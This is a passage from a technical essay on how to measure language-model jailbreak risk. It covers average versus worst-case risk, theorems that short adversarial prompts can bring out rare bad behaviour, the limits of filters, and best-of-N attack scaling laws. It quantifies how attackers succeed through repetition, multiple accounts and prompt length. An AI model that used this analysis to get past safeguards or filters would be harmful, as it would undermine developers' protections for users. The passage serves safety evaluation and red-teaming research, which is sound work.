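M is usually far larger than that for strings that ordinary users never type. Some attacks add a gibberish-looking string of tokens to a request. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even if D were uniform over these strings, an attacker who always sent the same one would have an M of about 10⁹⁴, and the bound on their average risk would be about 10⁸⁸. If D comes from logs in which the string never appears, D(x) is zero and no finite M exists.

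Well-written prompts can cause the same problem as gibberish. Long messages are rarely identical, so a well-written paragraph may appear only once in a billion logged queries. An attacker who always sends that paragraph has an M of a billion, which turns an average risk of one in a million into a bound of 1,000. Grouping similar prompts and comparing the weights of whole groups would help if similar prompts had similar risks, but Angell and colleagues' tests of paraphrases showed that they often don't.

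Evaluators can reduce M by changing D, for example by building it from 99% ordinary queries and 1% red-team prompts. Each red-team prompt is then at least a hundredth as likely under D as it is in the red team's own distribution, so M is at most 100 for an attacker who behaves exactly like the red team. If the average probability of an unsafe output over the mixture is one in a million, the average against that attacker is at most one in 10,000. There is no such guarantee against an attacker who uses a method the red team never tried.

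A more ambitious option is to make D broad enough to cover every input. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give some weight to every input a model might receive in deployment. The Alignment Research Center notes that adding increasing noise to training inputs eventually produces a uniform distribution over all inputs, including any catastrophic ones. But each input then has a minute weight. Under a uniform distribution over those 20-token strings, one string with a risk of 0.5 would add only about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁵ to the average. An evaluator could rule out such a string only by showing that the average was even smaller.

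At that scale, harmless accidents could easily outweigh the failures that matter, so Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe would have to be defined so that a model could never meet the definition by accident. The Alignment Research Center describes a harder case, in which a model acts catastrophically only when it receives an input that the red team can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve later. Random noise could in principle contain the solution, but a distribution that gave the solution a realistic probability would have to reflect the model's information about the future.

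### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers worked through much of this with image classifiers before chatbots were in wide use. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out three quantities. Let the loss of an image be 1 if the classifier gives it the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. Then:

- **Expected risk** is the average loss over images from D.
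- **Local adversarial risk** is also an average over images from D, but an attacker may first replace each image with the most damaging one within a small distance ε of it.
- **Worst-case risk** is the largest loss over every image to which D gives any weight at all.

Each quantity in this list is at least as large as the one before it. Uesato and colleagues ultimately care about worst-case risk but give two reasons why it is hard to compute. The time needed for an exhaustive search could grow exponentially with the size of the image. The searcher would also need to know the correct label of every possible image, which is the problem the classifier is supposed to solve. Local adversarial risk avoids the labelling problem because a slightly altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat".

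Even the local version requires finding the most damaging image near each original. In practice, researchers look for it with a search procedure called an attack. Because an attack can miss damaging images but any it finds are real, the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

A weak attack always makes the model look safer than it is, and running it on ten times as many images does not correct the error. Ordinary sampling error, by contrast, can make a test average too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

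Uesato and colleagues showed how wide the gap could be by attacking published defences with stronger methods. The table gives the share of images that each defended classifier still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that removes suspicious noise | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which makes images more typical of the training data | 75% | under 10% |
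| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | slightly under 47% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition in which it withstood over 100 attacks, but the attackers did not know which defence they faced. In the original test against a better-informed attacker, researchers created images to fool the undefended classifier and then passed them through the defence. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the defence and the classifier as one network and searched for images that fooled it.

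A detector that flagged unusual-looking images had the same weakness. It caught 99.7% of adversarial images when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker also searched for images the detector would classify as normal.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the damaging images that an attack finds, was the exception. The original attack failed and a different kind of attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues rightly call this evidence far from conclusive, because a second failed search still gives only a lower bound on the risk.

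Language models have since gone through a similar cycle. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked defended models with full access to their internals, and most of the configurations they tested had nearly 0% robustness. Text also has no convenient equivalent of the small distance ε, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

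### Which measure should evaluators prefer?

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) recommends good average performance where no single action would be catastrophic, and considers it important to avoid worst-case failures where catastrophic outcomes are possible. This is a sensible starting point, but who chooses the inputs also matters. If a medical chatbot could give a fatal answer but only well-meaning patients use it, the main concern is how often those patients will receive one. Average and aggregate risk address this directly, while the worst case may be a prompt that no patient would ever write.

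A developer can also use average risk to estimate the number of incidents. At a billion queries a day, an average risk of one in a million means about 1,000 unsafe answers daily, which helps the developer decide how many people to hire to handle them. A worst-case risk of 1 doesn't provide such an estimate, because the input that causes the unsafe answer could be sent a million times a day or once a century.

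There is also a technical case against focusing on the maximum. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that training image classifiers against the worst case is overly conservative, because guarding against a few rare alterations makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The maximum is also hard to compute. They propose counting an image as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a small share ρ of its possible alterations. When they measured robustness to 99% of alterations on a standard set of small photographs, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.

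*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) goes further towards average risk by measuring performance under random noise. It presents this measure as a complement to worst-case risk.

These compromises work better for noise and careless users than for determined attackers. If a request has 10,000 possible rewordings and the evaluator tolerates failure on 1% of them, up to 100 rewordings may still produce unsafe outputs. An attacker trying rewordings at random would need about 100 attempts to find one of these, or a single attempt if they already knew one. The rarity of failures is a persuasive reason not to train against every one, since trying to fix them all can make a model less useful, but it is a much weaker reason to tell the public that the model is secure.

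Worst-case risk may be a fair warning about all current models but no help in choosing between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its team found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. If the allowed set contains all text, the worst-case risk may well be close to 1 for every current model. The Institute also found that experts needed more and more time to discover jailbreaks for certain models, so the effort required can be used to rank systems even when their worst-case risk is about the same.

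Worst-case risk can still distinguish between models if the set of allowed attacks is narrower. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models on 1,500 attacks each, built from publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the search ended without success at $14,200, so FAR.AI could conclude only that the cost was higher than that.

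This is again Uesato and colleagues' lower bound, now reported with the resources the attack required. The zero counts show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a particular set of public techniques, but a better attack could still show that their worst-case risk is close to 1. The ranking is still informative because many attackers will use the same public techniques and can move to the weakest model.

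The definition of a universal jailbreak also combines a maximum with an average, and their order matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's paper on the tests, defines an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI averages over requests first and then looks for the best attack. Uesato and colleagues do the reverse, letting the attacker choose the best alteration for each image and then averaging over images.

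Suppose a domain has four harmful requests, and each of four attacks works on a different one. The best single attack succeeds on 25% of requests, so FAR.AI would record no universal jailbreak. But an attacker who tried all four attacks on every request would get all four harmful answers.

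## Whether a prompt can always bring out a rare behaviour

A model with a low average risk may or may not have a prompt on which it almost always fails. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that such a prompt must exist if the model meets certain conditions. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, they rate each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and study the model's expected score, which carries the same information as R(x) if every score is either −1 or +1.

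The main theorem shows that a prompt of a few sentences can almost fully bring out a model's rare tendency to behave badly. If the tendency is far rarer, the prompt only needs to be slightly longer. The abstract extends this result, within the framework, to "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", but the theorem's premises are stricter than that phrase suggests.

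### The premises

Imagine a writer who tosses a biased coin before starting a text. With a small probability a, he writes the whole text as a malicious person would. Otherwise he writes it as a decent person would. A reader who can't see the coin faces a mixture of two distributions:

P(text) = a × P₋(text) + (1 − a) × P₊(text)

P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The theorem treats a language model as such a writer, on three premises:

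1. The model is a mixture of this kind, with a greater than zero. The formula covers the whole text, including the prompt, so there is one coin toss per text and not one per sentence.
2. The bad component stays bad after any prompt. The expected score of its next sentence is never above γ, a negative number.
3. The components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the natural logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) by more than b on average. If b is 5, a sentence typical of the bad component is about e⁵, or 148, times as probable under that component as under the good one.

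### How a prompt shifts the odds

Someone who reads the beginning of a text can guess how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad component after a text s are

odds after s = a / (1 − a) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The first factor is the odds before reading anything, and the second is how much more probable the text is under the bad component. A model that is a mixture must continue the text according to these odds. If w is the bad component's updated weight, equal to odds / (1 + odds), then

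P(next sentence | s) = w × P₋(next sentence | s) + (1 − w) × P₊(next sentence | s)

The prompt doesn't change the model. It only changes which component the next sentence is likely to come from.

Now suppose an attacker samples a prompt of n sentences from P₋. By the third premise, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is more than nb on average over such samples. At least one sample must do as well as the average, so there is a prompt for which

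log(odds after s) > log(a / (1 − a)) + nb

Each sentence adds b to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power b. The table shows the resulting weight w for two starting weights when b is 5.

| Sentences in the prompt | w if log 1/a = 20 | w if log 1/a = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000000001 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
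| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.9999997 | 0.993 |

If the bad component gave only unsafe answers and the good component gave only safe ones, w would be the per-input risk. In the middle column, that risk would rise from below 1% after three sentences to above 99% after five.

Scores range from −1 to +1, so the model's expected score can exceed the bad component's by at most 2(1 − w). To push the model's expected score below γ + ε, where ε is the tolerated gap, Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of this length is enough:

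n = (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4) / b

(The calculation above would allow log 2 in place of log 4, so their proof has a little slack.)

The paper's experiments suggest that log 1/a could lie between 18 and 30 and b between 5 and 20. With log 1/a = 20, b = 5 and ε = 0.01, a prompt of (20 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 5 = 5.2 sentences is sufficient. Raising log 1/a to 30 reduces the bad component's weight about 22,000-fold, but increases the sufficient length by only two sentences, to 7.2. The same change could look like a large improvement in safety in a test on ordinary prompts.

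The formula guarantees only that at least one prompt of that length works. Wolf and colleagues also calculate how long a prompt drawn at random from the bad component must be to work with a given probability. This length depends on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies between draws. With the same a, b and ε as in the first example, their estimates of that variation give lengths from 10.4 to 40 sentences for a 90% chance of working.

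### System prompts, conversations and best-of-k selection

Developers often place protective instructions before the user's text. Wolf and colleagues model these as m sentences drawn from the good component, which push the odds in its favour. The attacker has to cancel that push, and the sufficient length grows by

(b′/b) × m + (σ/b) × √(m/δ) + 1

sentences. Here b′ is an upper limit on how strongly each protective sentence favours the good component on average, σ measures how much that varies, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With b′/b = 2, σ/b = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add 20 + 3.5 + 1, or 24.5, to the attacker's 5.2. A real system prompt may do better or worse than this, because developers write it for a purpose instead of sampling it from the good component.

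In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component. With the same figures, an attacker needs about 26 sentences in total if the model gives four one-sentence replies. Within this framework, he would do better to put everything into one prompt. But the calculation assumes that the replies come from the good component, and a reply that partly complies would presumably help him.

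A third defence is best-of-k selection, in which the system samples k answers and returns the one with the best score. If the scoring is perfect, a bad answer gets through only when all k are bad, which has probability w to the power k. To bring that probability close to 1, the attacker must shrink 1 − w by a further factor of k, which takes (log k)/b more sentences. With b at 5, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence if the system samples 100 answers to every query, and fewer than three if it samples a million.

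### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta had trained on human preferences. The theorem's prompts come from the bad component, but there is no natural way to extract it from a trained model. The researchers therefore built a stand-in by fine-tuning the same model on statements that expressed the undesired side of a behaviour. They tested two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

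They sampled ten prompts from the stand-in, fed each to the chat model, and collected 32 responses after every sentence. They classified the responses by hand, using only the first sentence of each. The chat model lost its good behaviour as the prompts grew longer, and its output distribution moved towards that of the stand-in, as the theory predicts when w approaches 1. For agreeableness, a line fitted to the first three sentences gave a value of about 3 for (log 1/a)/b, close to the length at which the behaviour changed. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

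This is good evidence that prompts built this way can work on a real model, but weaker evidence for the values of a and b, because the stand-in is a separate model rather than a part of the chat model.

The prompts' success also depended on how the stand-in's training statements were separated. The successful prompts came from a stand-in trained on statements separated by the markers that open and close a user's turn. Prompts from a second stand-in, trained on statements separated by line breaks, failed on the chat model. Wolf and colleagues used this second stand-in to estimate b at about 20 for agreeableness. The chat model represents the good component in that estimate, but the whole mixture in the prompting tests.

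The second stand-in, P₋, can't be a component of the chat model with a weight in the suggested range. If P₋ had weight a, the chat model would give every text at least a times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the log-likelihood ratio between P₋ and the whole model couldn't exceed log 1/a. The suggested maximum for this limit is 30, but at 20 per sentence the ratio reaches 40 after two sentences. The chat model may contain other bad components with more weight, but these measurements don't identify them.

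### Nonzero probability is not enough

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a bad sentence each time, whatever the prompt and whatever it has already written. No prompt can make a bad sentence more likely, even though the risk is above zero on every input.

The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no persistent bad component. Suppose it had one, with weight a, that wrote only bad sentences. The model would produce n bad sentences in a row with probability at least a, for every n. The actual probability is 10⁻¹⁸ for two sentences and 10⁻²⁷ for three, and it keeps falling towards zero as n grows, so a would have to be zero.

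A component that is bad only some of the time must still have a negative expected score, so if sentences score either −1 or +1, more than half of its sentences must be bad. A model that errs once in a billion sentences will also almost never produce long texts with that many bad sentences.

The model tosses the coin once per sentence instead of once per text, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones. The theorem assumes that bad behaviour comes in runs, with one bad sentence making another more likely. We can't tell whether it does from a measured risk of one in a billion.

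The example is artificial, since real language models respond strongly to context. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) give a reason to expect vulnerability without assuming a mixture. A network is surjective if, for every possible output, some input produces it. They prove that networks built like GPT models are surjective for all but a vanishingly small share of possible parameter settings, so training is very unlikely to end on an exception.

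The result depends on the architecture. The standard attention mechanism, which lets a model combine information from different tokens, is not almost always surjective by itself. It becomes so with the addition of the normalisation step and bypass connection common in modern models.

Jiang and Haghtalab stress that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it with feasible effort. Their proof also uses real-valued vectors as inputs, whereas typed text can supply only the vectors that correspond to tokens. The proof therefore doesn't give an attacker a prompt, or even a limit on how long the prompt would be. Wolf and colleagues do provide a length and a way to construct the prompt, but they rely on stronger assumptions.

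### How plausible are the premises?

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that training text comes from many sources, some polite and some toxic. A model that reproduces those sources is a weighted sum of them, and one can always sort the sources into two groups. They also trained a classifier on the internal activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which distinguished desired from undesired statements with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This shows that the model represents the difference, but a model could represent it even if its output distribution were not a sum of two persistent parts.

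The second premise is implausible taken literally. A malicious character asked to convert miles into kilometres would probably just answer, and the answer wouldn't score below zero. But the proof needs the premise only for the prompt it constructs, so a weaker version would be enough.

A greater limitation is that the guarantee covers only the next sentence. Working instructions for something dangerous may run to several pages, and a model could begin to comply and then stop. Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, which would change a and b. Their estimates come from short expressions of opinion, so they provide little evidence about long technical answers.

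The third premise can be relaxed. The attacker can still succeed if the separation shrinks as the prompt grows, as long as the total keeps growing without limit. Wolf and colleagues allow the separation to fall as b divided by a power of the prompt's length, provided the exponent is less than 1. If the nth sentence contributed 5/√n, the total after n sentences would be at least 5√n, and the attacker would need up to 27 sentences instead of 5.2. If it contributed 5/n², the total would never exceed about 8.2, and with log 1/a = 20 the odds would stay below one in 100,000 however long the prompt became.

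A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and an attacker can't use a prompt longer than that. The theorem's guarantee therefore can't hold "however small a is" for a real model. If the window held 1,000 sentences and b were 5, the theorem would guarantee nothing once log 1/a exceeded about 4,994. Estimates of log 1/a are only 18 to 30, so the window hardly restricts the attacker in practice.

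A developer could impose a much tighter limit on prompt length. With a cap of five sentences and the same b and ε, an attack would no longer be guaranteed to exist once log 1/a passed 19. This would not prove that the model is safe, because the formula gives only a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work.

### Does preference training make bad behaviour easier to reach?

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human preferences lowers a but raises b. They repeated their experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B without preference training and estimated b at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value.

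If the conjecture is right, training could shorten the sufficient prompt. For example, if training raises log 1/a from 5 to 20 and b from 1 to 5, the bad component's weight falls by a factor of 3.3 million, but the sufficient length for ε = 0.01 drops from 11 sentences to 5.2. The models didn't follow this pattern. After a single sentence, the version without preference training gave bad responses, while the chat model still gave only good ones.

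Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a partial test of the conjecture. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and they model it with the same rule. The odds on a task after n examples are its prior odds multiplied by

(p₁ / p₀)^(K × n)

where p₁ is the probability of an example under that task, p₀ its probability under the alternatives, and K a measure of how efficiently the model learns from each example. K × log(p₁/p₀) plays the same part as b.

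They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but didn't make the model learn it less readily from examples. This supports the claim that training lowers a. It also suggests that training doesn't lower b, but it doesn't suggest that training raises b.

A good fit to Bayes' rule doesn't prove that a model is a mixture, since other curves fit almost as well. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text that was a true mixture of five known sources. A logistic curve fit the complete results slightly better than the Bayesian one, but when they fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the data, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest most accurately. Fine-tuning on one source shifted the prior more slowly in larger models, so suppressing a behaviour may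 take more training in a large model.

### A statistical argument for jailbreaks

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The argument rests on three main assumptions:

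- The concept alone determines which answers are possible. Rewording the query changes only their probabilities.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove them from the possible answers.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance d in the harmful direction.

With N possible answers, a model's response to a prompt is a list of N probabilities. Su and colleagues count the prompt as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, which amounts to R(x) ≥ p. They set p low because an attacker can ask about 1/p times to get one harmful answer. Treating the trained model as a random draw from the models that training could produce, they show that the attacker finds a jailbreak with probability at least

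1 − c × (1 − Φ(z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity z rises with the attacker's reach d and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor c measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with models spread evenly over all possible lists of probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, with p = 0.1 and d = 0.05. Su and colleagues' approximate formula gives z = 1.58, so 1 − Φ(z) is 0.057. If c is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 94% of the time. If c is 10, the guaranteed success rate falls to 43%, and if c is above about 17.5, there is no guarantee. Safety training is meant to make c large. Su and colleagues call jailbreaks unavoidable in the theorem's title, but they add the condition that training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe area.

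Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to outnumber safe ones because a training corpus contains many ways of expressing the same harmful content. But a single refusal can have 99.99% of the probability, however many harmful answers share the rest. Their third assumption, that an attacker can shift the probabilities by rewording the prompt, also takes for granted much of what the argument is meant to establish. Wolf and colleagues instead derive that shift from the text of the prompt.

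The analysis led Su and colleagues to propose a change to preference training, which usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The penalty helps to preserve the model's usefulness, but on a harmful prompt it pulls the new model towards one that still gives harmful answers. They therefore replace the harmful prompt in the penalty with a safer version, for example by adding an instruction to follow ethical standards. The new model then stays close to the earlier model's answers to the safer prompt.

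Compared with the standard method, this one lowered the average success rate across a range of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The gains were modest, and most of the attacks still succeeded fairly often. The tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show whether the method made rare harmful answers rarer, which is what the theory is about.

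### What a filter changes

Wolf and colleagues consider a fixed model that an attacker can influence only through text. A developer can also add a filter that blocks harmful prompts or answers. Any answer that the filter always blocks has zero probability of reaching the user, whatever the prompt. The theorem's conclusion would therefore not hold for a system with a perfect filter, because no bad answer from the model's bad component would reach the user.

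If a filter catches 99% of the bad component's unsafe answers, the risk on a prompt that drives w close to 1 falls from nearly 1 to about 0.01. That is still far above the risk on ordinary prompts.

The attacker can also aim for the answers that the filter misses. If these form a separate persistent component, it starts with a weight of 0.01 × a, which raises log 1/a by 4.6. With b at 5, the attacker needs about one more sentence to reach it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports tests in which the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more computation but levelled off above zero, although a simple keyword-based judge labelled the outputs.

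In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, and that screening outputs can also be infeasible. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that works for every model, but it does not rule out useful filters for existing models.

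## How risk grows with repeated attempts

A dangerous prompt can exist without anyone having found it. An attacker's chance of finding one depends on what he knows and how often he can try, and neither average risk nor worst-case risk takes this into account. An evaluator can do so by choosing a class of attackers and a number of attempts k:

risk at budget k = the highest probability, for any attacker in the class, of at least one unsafe output within k attempts

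The definition of the attacker class has to state what attackers can see and whether they can adapt. Attackers may see only the model's answers, or they may also see token probabilities or have the model's weights. They may have to prepare all k prompts in advance, or they may be able to rewrite each prompt after reading the last answer. The budget also has to include work done elsewhere. Someone with a copy of an open model can test a million prompts on their own computer and send only the best one to a chatbot that runs the same model, so a limit on k alone would hardly restrain them.

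Average and worst-case risk set limits on this measure. Suppose the model treats every attempt afresh, and the class includes someone who draws prompts at random from the input distribution D. Then

1 − (1 − average risk)ᵏ ≤ risk at budget k ≤ 1 − (1 − worst-case risk)ᵏ

The left side is the risk when prompts are drawn at random. The right side is an upper limit even for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, because no single attempt can have a risk above the worst case. For model B in the earlier comparison, which fails only on one rare prompt, the limits at 1,000 attempts are 0.1% and 100%, and where the risk falls between them depends on how well the attacker searches. For model A, both limits are 0.1%.

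### Repeating one input

Suppose an attacker sends the same input k times and each answer has a probability p of being unsafe. If the attempts are independent, all k answers are safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 0.0001, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000. As long as k × p is well below 1, where k is the number of attempts, doubling the attempts almost doubles the chance of success. After that, each extra attempt adds less, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 attempts.

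Attempts are often not independent. Under greedy decoding, the same input returns almost the same answer every time, so repeating it gains nothing unless the attacker changes the wording. When the risk varies from one attempt to the next, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where pⱼ is the probability that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. An attacker who learns from failures raises the later terms. If p started at 0.0001 and doubled after every 100 failures, 1,000 attempts would succeed more than 99.99% of the time instead of 9.5%.

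Monitoring can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by limiting how many an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 0.0001 probability of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has only about a 1% chance of succeeding before the ban, no matter how many attempts he is willing to make. With 100 accounts, his chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 63%. A ban therefore protects the model only to the extent that new accounts are expensive or the provider can link them to the same person.

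### When some requests are harder than others

Evaluators usually test an attack on a set of harmful requests and report the share for which it obtained at least one unsafe output. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that this share grows in a regular way when an attacker keeps sending randomly altered versions of each request, a method known as best-of-N. The share of requests that had produced no unsafe output after k attempts seemed to follow a power law, falling in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power. This is much slower than the exponential fall of (1 − p)ᵏ.

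*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially for each request but more slowly when averaged over requests. The easy requests break early, so those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The average follows a power law if enough requests have a per-attempt risk close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, had too few such requests, and its results did not follow a power law.

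The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how risks vary. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and gives a risk of p a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The average risk is a / (a + b). By Bayes' rule, the requests that survive k attempts follow a Beta distribution too, with b + k in place of b, so their average risk is only a / (a + b + k). Multiplying together the shares that survive each attempt gives

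unbroken share after k attempts = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For large k, this is roughly a constant times k⁻ᵃ. The table compares a Beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 50, whose average risk is about 1%, with a set of requests that each have a risk of exactly 1%.

| Attempts per request | Share broken, equal risks | Share broken, Beta risks | Average risk of unbroken requests, Beta |
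|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 0.048% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 93% | 0.005% |

One attempt per request is not enough to distinguish these two cases. With equal risks, the share of requests that have not yet produced an unsafe output halves every 69 attempts, whereas with the Beta risks, each halving eventually takes three times as many further attempts as the attacker has already made. A smaller value of the parameter a makes this decline slower because it puts more requests close to zero risk.

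### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that each request has a fixed risk under a given attack, model and judge, that these risks follow a Beta distribution, and that attempts on the same request are independent.

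The evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of a and b that make those counts most probable. The prediction for a larger number of attempts N is then

unbroken share after N = unbroken share after n × (n / N)ᵃ

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.5, the formula predicts that 12.6% will survive 1,000. Only a comes from the fitted distribution. The evaluator observed the 40% directly, so errors in the fit affect the prediction less.

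The simpler baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true risk, so it assigns zero risk to a request with no successes in 100 attempts, however many more attempts follow. But a request with a one-in-a-thousand risk per attempt has a 90% chance of producing no unsafe output in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. The baseline therefore tends to underestimate risk.

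Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two judges and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true figures, then predicted success at 1,000 attempts from samples of 100. Over the 12 combinations, SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its table of results supports 1.66.)

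A single attempt can also be a poor basis for comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds a machine-generated string to the request succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly alters letters. By 15 attempts the random alterations had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generated strings. The fitted values of a were 0.37 for the random alterations and 0.16 for the generated strings, so the attack with the larger a gained more from repetition. One passage in the paper associates a small a with rapid growth, which contradicts the paper's formula.

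SABER mostly understated the risk: its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six points. The Beta distribution also passed the researchers' test of fit in only nine cases. It never gives a request a risk of exactly zero, so the model predicts that every request will break eventually. If a filter makes 10% of requests unbreakable, the attack success rate will level off at 90%. Feng and colleagues extend the formula to allow for this, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a risk of zero from one in 100,000.

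An evaluator with a fixed total number of attempts may get a more precise estimate by spreading them over more requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes a method that allocates attempts among requests as results come in and also fits a Beta distribution. The method's predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were closer to the true values than those of earlier methods, whose errors grew with the number of attempts.

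### Polynomial and exponential regimes

The power law depends on there being requests with risks arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, ask what happens without them. Let s be the highest probability of a safe answer that any request approaches, and let ν describe how rare requests near that limit are, with a larger ν meaning they are rarer. For large k, they show that

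unbroken share ≈ C × k⁻ᵛ × sᵏ

(the exponent of k is −ν, and C is a constant). If s is 1, the last factor disappears and leaves a power law, which they call the polynomial regime. The Beta model is an example, with ν equal to a. If s is below 1, even the safest request has some minimum risk, and the last factor eventually dominates, which they call the exponential regime. With s at 0.9, that factor is about 0.00003 after 100 attempts.

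According to Halder and colleagues, the share of requests that remain unbroken after repeated attempts shifts from a power-law decline to a much faster one when an attack is strong relative to the model's safety training. They generated adversarial text with two automated methods, added it to harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and sampled each model repeatedly. The models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters and included versions of Llama and OLMo. They used Mistral-7B to judge the answers. For the safest requests to Llama-3.2-3B, the probability of a safe answer was close to 1 without added text and about 0.9 under attack. The attack also made the model's unbroken share drop much faster than a power law. An OpenAI model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack.

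They also compare a language model to a spin glass, a system of many small magnets that pull on one another in conflicting ways and can settle into many different arrangements. Each magnet stands for a token, one group of arrangements counts as unsafe, and the adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that makes that group more likely. A weak field produces the polynomial regime and a strong field produces the exponential one. The match with real models is only qualitative, but the formula for the unbroken share doesn't depend on the analogy.

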